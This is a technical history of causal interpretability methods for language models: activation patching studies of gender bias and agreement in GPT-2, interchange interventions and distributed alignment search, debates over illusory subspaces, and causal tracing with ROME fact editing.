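To study the neurons, Vig and colleagues made 2,873 prompts by combining 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ cried because", with 169 professions. For the attention heads, they adapted sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test whether programs rely on stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. Here the treatment changed "she" to "he", and the outcome was the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one.

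In their attention-head experiments, Vig and colleagues patched the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, not the heads' output vectors. Jain and Wallace had also altered attention weights, but their critics objected that a real model might never produce the altered values. Vig and colleagues avoided this objection by copying weights that the same model had produced on the other version of the sentence.

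They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and a copy of the small one with random weights. The table gives the average total effects.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
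| Extra large | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

On the profession prompts, changing the word had almost no effect on the random model, so the effect in the other models must come from training. The gap between the random model and the smallest trained ones is much narrower on the other two datasets. Vig and colleagues also filtered the data behind these figures, removing examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones. This left 87 of the 160 Winobias examples for GPT-2 small. Without the filter, that model's effect on Winobias was 0.115, less than half the figure in the table.

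### A few heads and many neurons

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects on Winobias than the rest. To find out how many heads were needed to match the effect of patching all 144, Vig and colleagues started with the most influential head and kept adding whichever head raised the joint effect most. Ten were enough, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. The researchers found no such concentration in the random model.

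Many of the other 134 heads lower the effect, so patching all 144 measures the net of increases and decreases. Ten heads that all raise the effect can match that net result even if dozens of others matter.

The leading heads seemed to have different roles. In one example, head 10 of layer 5 attended to the stereotypical person, head 8 of the same layer attended to the words just after that person, and head 6 of layer 4 attended to the other person. In 2019, Vig had already linked the first of these heads to pronouns by visualizing its attention.

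Vig and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and added up the effects. The sum differed from the effect of patching all the heads together by 0.7 to 11.3 percent, depending on the model, and they concluded that the heads work largely independently. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a transformer. They add up when changing a head's attention weights has about the same effect whichever pronoun is in the prompt, and Vig and colleagues confirmed that this was approximately true.

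The individual effects of neurons in GPT-2 small, by contrast, added up to 4.0, while patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. In the extra-large model the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues took this to mean that neurons reinforce one another.

Part of the gap between the summed and joint effects comes from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose ten neurons each independently multiply the ratio by 1.5. Their individual indirect effects are 0.5 each and sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 57.7, for a joint effect of 56.7. If effects were measured on the logit difference, those of the same ten neurons would add up. By a rough calculation, individual effects totaling 4.0 across thousands of independent neurons would give a joint effect of about 54 in GPT-2 small, nearly half of what Vig and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives only about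 17 for the extra-large model, so ratios alone cannot explain its result. The choice of measure hardly matters for the attention heads, because their effects on Winobias were small enough that adding and multiplying give similar answers.

About 4 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to match the full effect, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This early concentration is partly expected, because the two prompts differ in only one word, and replacing that word's whole embedding is the same as changing the word. The smaller rise in effect in GPT-2's middle layers is more informative about what the model does with the word afterwards.

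Vig and colleagues repeated some of the tests on five other types of model. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, which can predict text from left to right as GPT-2 does, a few heads again accounted for most of the effect. Results were mixed for BERT and two models based on it, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. These models fill in masked words, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. In the larger BERT model, the effect looked concentrated under one scoring method and spread out under another. In all five models, the effect of neurons also varied across layers differently than in GPT-2, and the researchers had no compelling explanation for this.

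### From bias to grammar

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to a different problem, subject-verb agreement. Sebastian Gehrmann, Yonatan Belinkov and Stuart Shieber worked on both this study and the earlier one. The treatment changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, for example "author" to "authors". The outcome was the probability of the verb form that was wrong for the original subject, divided by the probability of the right form.

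They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In two, the verb directly follows its subject, and in the other four, one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause comes between them.

With this outcome, a model that favours the right verb by 40 to 1 after the singular subject and by 50 to 1 after the plural one has a total effect of 40 × 50 − 1, or 1,999. When subject and verb were adjacent, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. Models with random weights scored close to zero. The larger effects for agreement make sense, since English grammar requires a verb to agree with its subject but doesn't require a nurse to be a woman.

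Finlayson and colleagues found that larger models did not have consistently larger effects. Putting adverbs before the verb increased the effect, which they attributed to adverbs signalling that a verb is coming. Putting a phrase with another noun between the subject and the verb reduced it. GPT-2 medium, which they examined most closely on this point, preferred the correct verb form more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones in every structure.

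The main result was that separating the subject from the verb changed which layers of GPT-2 had the largest indirect effects. When the two were adjacent, the neurons' effects grew steadily towards the top layer. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only the second. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent. They guessed that XLNet has a single mechanism because it learns from sentences in many word orders.

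The position of the patch may explain part of this. Vig and colleagues had patched neurons at the changed word, and Finlayson and colleagues followed their approach. If the neurons are at the subject's position, then in "The athlete" they are also at the last position, where GPT-2 predicts the verb, so even the top layer can affect the answer. In "The athlete gently", GPT-2 predicts the verb one position later. Patching the top layer at "athlete" then has no effect, because no attention heads remain to carry the change to the next position. XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, which could explain why it never showed the first pattern. GPT-2 may still have two mechanisms, but the curves alone are weak evidence for them.

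Finlayson and colleagues also checked whether the same neurons matter in different structures. For each pair of structures, they counted how many neurons were shared among the 5 percent in each layer with the largest indirect effects. They compared these overlaps with a similarity score based on features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, similar structures tended to share more neurons. The researchers chose that layer because its overlaps matched the score best. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) later examined whether other kinds of agreement share units.

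The method did not work for attention heads. Effects were positive for some heads and negative for others, with sums near zero, and Finlayson and colleagues thought they might be noise. This is possibly because a head attends to much the same words in "The author" and "The authors", so patching its attention weights would change almost nothing, even if the head carries the subject's number to the verb. Zeroing heads gave more consistent results, and one head in the bottom layer mattered in every structure, but zeroing also removes information unrelated to number. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), causal studies of grammatical mechanisms shared between constructions had still mostly not examined attention heads.

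Causal mediation analysis therefore carried over to new settings, at least for neurons. Jeoung and Diesner also used it in *What Changed?* (2022) to study how attempts to remove gender bias alter a model's neurons, layers and attention.

### Choices that later drew criticism

Both studies reduced the output to a choice between two words. That suits English verbs, but a NeurIPS reviewer asked how the method would find a neuron that encodes one topic out of twenty. Vig and colleagues acknowledged that gender is not binary either and ran a further test with "person" and "they". The total effects were only about 7 to 13, and the neurons' effects were spread more evenly across the layers. This test was ambiguous, because "they" might refer to a group. Finlayson and colleagues warned that by popularising a method that is easiest to apply to binary cases, they might complicate work on questions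 that need a more nuanced measure.

Most of the measurements also changed one component at a time, which can miss heads that duplicate each other's function. The earlier ablations of single heads had the same problem. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, few enough to test, but about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Vig and colleagues built up a set one head at a time, which makes the search feasible but can miss heads that matter only in combination. Adding neurons one at a time would have taken too much computation, so they ranked the neurons by individual effect and added them in batches of 96. Interactions between mediators remained a problem for activation patching in general.

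The prompts were very similar. Every profession prompt began with "The", a profession and a short phrase, and a reviewer doubted that the findings would hold for more complex sentences. Even small differences in wording changed the model's predictions. When the subject was "woman", "she" was from 2.5 to 45.1 times as probable as "he", depending on the template.

Changing "nurse" to "man" also introduces a word that is male by definition, so "he" is the expected pronoun after it and not a sign of bias. A model with no preference after "nurse" (a ratio of 1) but the same ratio of 13.1 after "man" would still have a total effect of 12.1. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry the ordinary meaning of "man" and have little to do with stereotypes about nurses. One reviewer complained that the paper neither defined bias nor linked it to the treatment effect. Vig and colleagues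 did find larger total effects for professions that people rated as more strongly gendered, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, so stereotypes do account for some of what they measured.

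## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction, from 2020

While Vig and colleagues were measuring how much of an effect passes through a component, a group based mostly at Stanford began using the same swap operation to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The algorithm predicts what the network should output after each swap, so a swap can show that the prediction is wrong, whereas an indirect effect can have any size. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) called the operation an interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*.

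Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) had used a similar test in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They studied a recurrent network that had learned SCAN, a task of turning short commands into sequences of actions, and found a symbolic structure that closely approximated its internal vectors. When they edited the vectors to fit a different symbolic structure, the network's output changed as their analysis predicted.

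### Testing an algorithm for addition

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues explained the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose we think the network first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain group of neurons holds S.

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, 1, 2, 3. S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 4, 5, 6, where S is 9.
3. Go back to the base input, set S to 9 and finish the calculation. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
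4. Run the network on both inputs, copy the activation of the chosen neurons from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

The adding network from the start of this history fails this test because its output depends only on the unit that holds the total. Copying the unit that holds S leaves the output at 6, whereas copying the unit that holds the total changes it to 15.

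A single swap is weak evidence. If the neurons held b + c instead, the network would also output 12 in this example, because 5 + 6 + 1 is 12. With 4, 5, 9 as the source, the original hypothesis still predicts 12 but the rival predicts 15.

If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs and every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but still gives the right answer when somebody intervenes on one of its variables. Real networks rarely agree this well with an algorithm, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

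accuracy = matching swaps / all swaps tested

This number needs a baseline. If the source is 2, 1, 6, then S is 3 in both runs, so the algorithm predicts no change and even a unit with no effect on the output passes. On a yes-or-no task, about half the predictions may hold by chance.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt about what the neurons hold. If they held a and b separately and a later layer added them, copying their values would still turn 6 into 12.

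### Experiments on natural language inference

The 2020 study used 2,678 sentence pairs in which one word was replaced with a more general or more specific one. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. A two-step algorithm can solve the task by finding the relation between the two words, then reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

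A version of BERT trained on ordinary inference data got 94.4 percent of the pairs without "not" right, but only 2.2 percent of those with it. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it reached 90 percent on negated pairs with new words. Geiger and colleagues then looked for where this model stored the relation between the words, considering 12 layers at each of three token positions, or 36 locations in all. Linear probes could read the relation accurately at 34 of them.

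The swaps gave a much narrower result. The team first ran a smaller trial at all 36 locations and picked the most promising one, in the third layer at the changed word of the second sentence. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. The algorithm did not fit the whole dataset, so they searched for subsets in which every swap gave the predicted answer and found ones of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸.

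That calculation rules out chance, but the largest subset is less than 4 percent of the data and contains only 13 of the 69 more specific words. So at that location, the algorithm describes BERT on a few groups of related examples. Geiger and colleagues noted that larger subsets might exist, because they fully tested only one location and used a quick search that can miss the best answer.

The 2021 study used harder sentence pairs, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm for these pairs compares matching words in the two sentences and moves up a tree from nouns and adjectives to noun phrases, then to whole sentences. BERT answered 88.5 percent of the test pairs correctly, and an LSTM 46.3 percent.

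For each step in the tree, the team took 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly and tried a swap for each of the million ordered pairs at each candidate location. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap worked in both directions and at least one swap changed the answer. For almost every step, the sets were much larger for BERT than for the LSTM. Again, probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, even when judged by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, while swaps worked at only a few locations.

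This result is less surprising because BERT was also trained on labelled phrase pairs for each step of the tree. Without them, its accuracy fell to 54.5 percent. The experiment therefore shows that BERT used intermediate results it had been taught, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would discover them unaided.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turned the test into a training method that rewards a network when its outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. BERT models given only additional examples answered questions very well but had very low interchange intervention accuracy. So a network can give the algorithm's answers without following its steps, at least at the location tested.

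### Rotating before swapping

All of these experiments swapped whole neurons or whole vectors. This can miss a variable that the network spreads over neurons it also uses for something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, gave an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a network that checks whether both are 1:

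h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

A positive output means "true". With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, copying h1 from the source would change the answer to "true" if h1 held the first input. The copy changes h1 from −0.34 to 0.60, but the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false".

The network keeps the two inputs separate, but along different axes, because its weights rotate the point (x1, x2) by 20 degrees. Rotating (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 exactly. If we then copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate forward again, we get h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The output is now 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts.

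In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and the number of coordinates to give each variable, and starts with a random rotation matrix R. For each pair of inputs, the new activation is

h_new = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_base + m ∘ Rh_source]

The list m has a 1 for each coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for the rest, ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The network finishes its run from h_new, and gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction.

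Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, and A, B, C, C is false. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy (in percent) in the network's first layer, on the data used to learn the rotation. Chance is about 50%.

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Best group of neurons found by search |
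|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100 | 60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99 | 64 |
| Which object comes first | 52 | 50 |

All three algorithms solve the task, but only those that compare objects fit the network. The team then used a second rotation to try to split the coordinates for "the first pair matches" and recover the first object's identity, but accuracy stayed around 51 percent. This suggests that the network computed the comparison and discarded the objects' identities.

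The same check overturned part of the 2020 interpretation. DAS reached 100 percent accuracy in layer 9 of a BERT model trained on the sentences about flowers and plants, for an algorithm that stores the relation between the two words. But the coordinates could be split, with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, into one part for each word's identity. This part of BERT seemed to hold the two words, like neurons that carry a and b side by side, and the comparison seemed to happen in later layers. The 100 percent accuracy alone could not distinguish this from storing the relation itself.

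### A price check in Alpaca

DAS still required researchers to guess how many coordinates each variable needs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, had the method learn that number too, and applied the new version to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They told Alpaca to say yes only if a price fell between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it answered correctly 85 percent of the time.

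One way to do this is to record in a variable whether the price is above the lower limit, then check the upper limit. Suppose the base price is 3.50, so the answer is yes, while the source price is below its own lower limit. Copying the variable from the source should change the base answer to no.

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task. The scores below are the best over all the layers and positions tested.

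| Variables in the algorithm | DAS (%) | Random rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 90 | about 50 |
| Above the lower limit, and below the upper limit | 86 | about 50 |
| Midpoint between the limits | 70 | about 60 |
| Both limits, stored as one range | 72 | about 60 |

The first two fit Alpaca far better, which suggests that Alpaca compares the price with each limit. The 90 percent score is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached on its own.

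A rotation of Alpaca's 4,096-entry vectors has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so DAS might create a match that the model never uses. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the learned rotations in new settings. A rotation learned with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 scored 94 percent with those limits and 95 percent with the limits 2.51 and 5.51. Rotations for the two-variable algorithm scored 83 percent both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

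They also applied DAS to a model of the same design with random weights. Some rotations scored as high as 69 percent, although always predicting the most common answer would score 66. All of them fell to zero in the new settings. The transfer tests are therefore stronger evidence about Alpaca than the original scores, though they cannot rule out an untested algorithm.

### Waking a dormant pathway

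Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a different objection. Even when a swap along some direction changes the output exactly as predicted, the model may not normally use that direction.

They demonstrated this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

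The number passes through h3. The first unit varies with x but is not connected to the output. The second is dormant. It is always 0 on real inputs, but changing it would affect the output.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher measures how far each activation extends along v and moves the base activation by the difference:

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the patch is along a direction halfway between h1 and h2, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, but the patch adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch has moved information from h1, which doesn't affect the output, into h2, which does, while h3, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1.

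Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. The feed-forward part of each layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on later computation, and a direction can combine one of these with a dormant dimension.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in prompts like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to pick the other name. It had found no significant role for the feed-forward part of layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads. The team used DAS to find one direction in that feed-forward part, and another in the residual stream just after it, where patching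 would make the model behave as if the names had come in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What was patched | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in layer 8's neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
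| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| All of layer 8's neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part the later heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

Patching all of layer 8's neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, whereas it should have worked at least roughly as well as patching one direction if those neurons normally carried the signal. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues consider the stream less prone to the problem because every earlier component's contribution to a position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch there.

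The test prompts used new names, places and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because directions that everyone agrees are genuine also fail it.

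Their example was h3 in the copying network. The direction of h3 is (0, 0, 1), but the output depends on the activation only through the direction (0, 2, 1), so part of h3's direction has no effect. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this shorter vector gives 1.8, whereas patching along h3 gives 5. The test would therefore reject h3, even though h3 carries the number.

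This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did with such vectors, removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues thought rescaling would make it larger. The patch along the rescaled vector changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. But the illusory direction leads to the same rescaled vector, so it would pass the test too. The toy network has only one output, which makes it too simple to show whether the test can separate genuine directions from illusory ones.

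The reply is still right on the more general point that a genuine representation may include a part with no effect. The activations a network produces cover only some of the possible directions, and these need not line up with the directions that later layers use. Makelov and colleagues had themselves observed that rotating the hidden units of the copying network can make the illusory direction take over the role of h3. They argued that this ambiguity is less of a concern in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

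Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. They thought a patch that flips at most 4.2 percent of answers had failed to find anything, while their study of Alpaca had produced accuracies around 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference because several components often contribute to one signal. For example, three components that each removed about half of the difference would together reverse the answer.

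The low flip rate weakens the claim that DAS would have misled anyone in this case. But a shift of 46.7 percent from one direction still needs explaining when the whole layer has the opposite effect. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel, though Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely in so many layers. Either way, the layer as a whole does not normally push the model towards the name that the patch favours. Comparing the direction with the whole component is an easy check that does not depend on how one defines an illusion.

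### Unlimited freedom in the map

A rotation is only one way to relate a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, provided that they can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

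- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Each layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At each layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that an activation identifies the input it came from. A sufficiently complicated map can then determine which inputs supplied the swapped parts and output an activation that produces the same answer as the algorithm. Tiago Pimentel, a co-author, and his colleagues had made a similar argument about probes in 2020, when they showed that BERT's vectors contain all the grammatical information in a sentence.

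The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations worked well in the network's first layer and poorly in its third, as in the original DAS study. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, and they also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights.

The team then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences about two people. Their algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size and reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most powerful map was nearly perfect from the start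 of training. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did.

These results strongly suggest that a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence about the network. The map can learn the task itself, as Hewitt and Liang had warned that a large probe can. The results also suggest checking whether the map generalises. Accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and Wu and colleagues' random model had also failed in new settings. A map that works on new names, formats and contexts is stronger evidence, and Sutter and colleagues argue that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. Some of their maps did work on new examples with familiar names, and they leave open why.

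They also list limits to the theorem. Some networks may not be able to produce every output, and some may give two inputs the same activation. The proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map. For the algorithm that only stores the first object, even their non-linear maps stayed near 50 percent, probably because they were too small.

One response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation for a causal variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This makes linear maps a reasonable starting point, but it is weaker evidence that large models never represent causal variables non-linearly, because most searches have used methods that could find only linear representations.

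Linearity also doesn't settle which explanation is right. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that several algorithms can match the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if an algorithm and a network agree exactly under matching interventions, this may not show where in the network each variable is.

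*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also produce false matches by linking unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the algorithm. In one test, a map made the grammatical gender of a subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but they failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map. The paper therefore recommends using flexible maps when simple ones fail, then checking whether the pathway they find is one of these imitations.

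## Causal tracing of stored facts, 2022 to 2023

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a GPT model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Unlike testing whether a network follows an algorithm, this doesn't require a researcher to propose an algorithm first. They looked for the location with activation patching, then rewrote the weights there so that the model gave a different answer.

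This work brought patching to a much wider audience than the studies of gender bias and grammar had. The question of where a model stores a fact is easy to understand, the results fit in one figure, and the method works on any fact the model predicts correctly, without a carefully matched second prompt. Meng and colleagues also released their code, an interactive notebook and CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. Many later studies of factual recall reused CounterFact.

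### Damaging a prompt and repairing it

Meng and colleagues' method, which they called causal tracing, uses three runs of the model. The probabilities below come from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), in which Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a variant of one that Meng and colleagues had used.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it is, and the researcher saves every activation. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
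2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and leaves the other words alone. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but sets one activation, at one layer and one token, back to its clean value.

The measurements are

Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

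where P is the probability of the right answer. If restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, its indirect effect would be 0.399, out of a total effect of 0.922.

Vig and colleagues had copied activations from a run on a changed prompt into a run on the original. Causal tracing instead copies them from the original run into one where the subject's embeddings are scrambled. A large indirect effect therefore means that copying one activation is enough to restore much of the correct answer's probability.

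The researcher builds the heat map that made the method famous by repeating the third run once for every combination of token and layer. The rows are tokens, the columns are layers, and the shade of each cell shows the probability recovered there. This prompt has nine tokens and GPT-2 XL, the main model in the study, has 48 layers, so one map would take 432 restored runs. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise for each prompt.

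The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. With noise a third as large, the predictions barely changed, which left too little change to reverse. Adding noise avoids the need for a second subject, but the resulting embeddings match no real word. Researchers later compared noise with other kinds of corruption.

### A peak at the end of the subject

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.5 percent in the corrupted ones, and the team reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows where different kinds of activation had their largest average effects. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward or attention layer had almost no effect, so the team restored these outputs in ten neighbouring layers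 at once.

| Restored activations | Token | Centre of the peak | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last of the subject | Layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Feed-forward outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | Layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the prompt | Layer 32 | about 8 |

The late peak at the end of the prompt is expected because the model predicts the next token from that position, so restoring the top layer there recovers the original answer by construction. The new finding was the early peak at the last token of the subject, well before the model produces its answer. Restoring a single vector there recovered almost half of the total effect. Attention outputs at the same token had an average effect of only 1.6 points, which suggested that most of the early effect came from the feed-forward layers.

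Averaged traces hide a good deal of variation in which token is decisive. For "Windows Media Player", it was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was not "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the title "Madame" seemed to determine the answer. That looks more like a sensible guess about a Frenchwoman than a stored fact about her, but causal tracing cannot distinguish the two.

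### Severing a pathway

The clean vector at layer 15 affects the answer in two ways. Attention heads can carry it directly to later positions, or feed-forward layers further up can process it first. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues used the same approach as in the toy network at the start of this history, where holding h3 at its old value isolated the direct effect of h1.

They first saved the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token during the corrupted run. They then restored the clean stream at that token in one layer, as before, but held the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had much effect, but restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. When they did the same with the attention outputs instead, this difference between lower and higher layers did not appear.

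The result indicates that the middle feed-forward layers process the subject in a way the model needs, and that they have largely finished by the higher layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that each of these layers takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties of it, and that attention then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. The test fits this account, but it would give much the same result if the feed-forward layers only put the subject's name into a form that attention heads could use to look up the fact themselves.

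Severing may also work less well for attention than for feed-forward layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated both experiments on newer models. In GPT and LLaMA models, they found the same role for early feed-forward layers as earlier work had. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect, yet severing those layers hardly mattered. When they set the outputs to zero instead, they found that early attention did contribute. They concluded that severing does not suppress attention enough. Zeroing has its own problems, so the disagreement leaves some doubt about both tests.

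### Rewriting the fact

Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME) to change a stored fact permanently, rather than for a single run. ROME edits the weights of one feed-forward layer. The layer's second matrix, W, multiplies a vector of neuron activations, k, to produce the output Wk. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is the key and Wk is the stored value.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher records the key k* that the layer computes at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. Gradient descent then finds an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally, a formula gives the change to W that produces v* from k* while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

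W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0), the edit changes only the first column of W, so the key (0, 1) produces the same output as before.

On 7,500 CounterFact statements, ROME's edits made the new answer more probable than the true one essentially every time, and in 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model wrote that the tower stood across from St. Peter's Basilica. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

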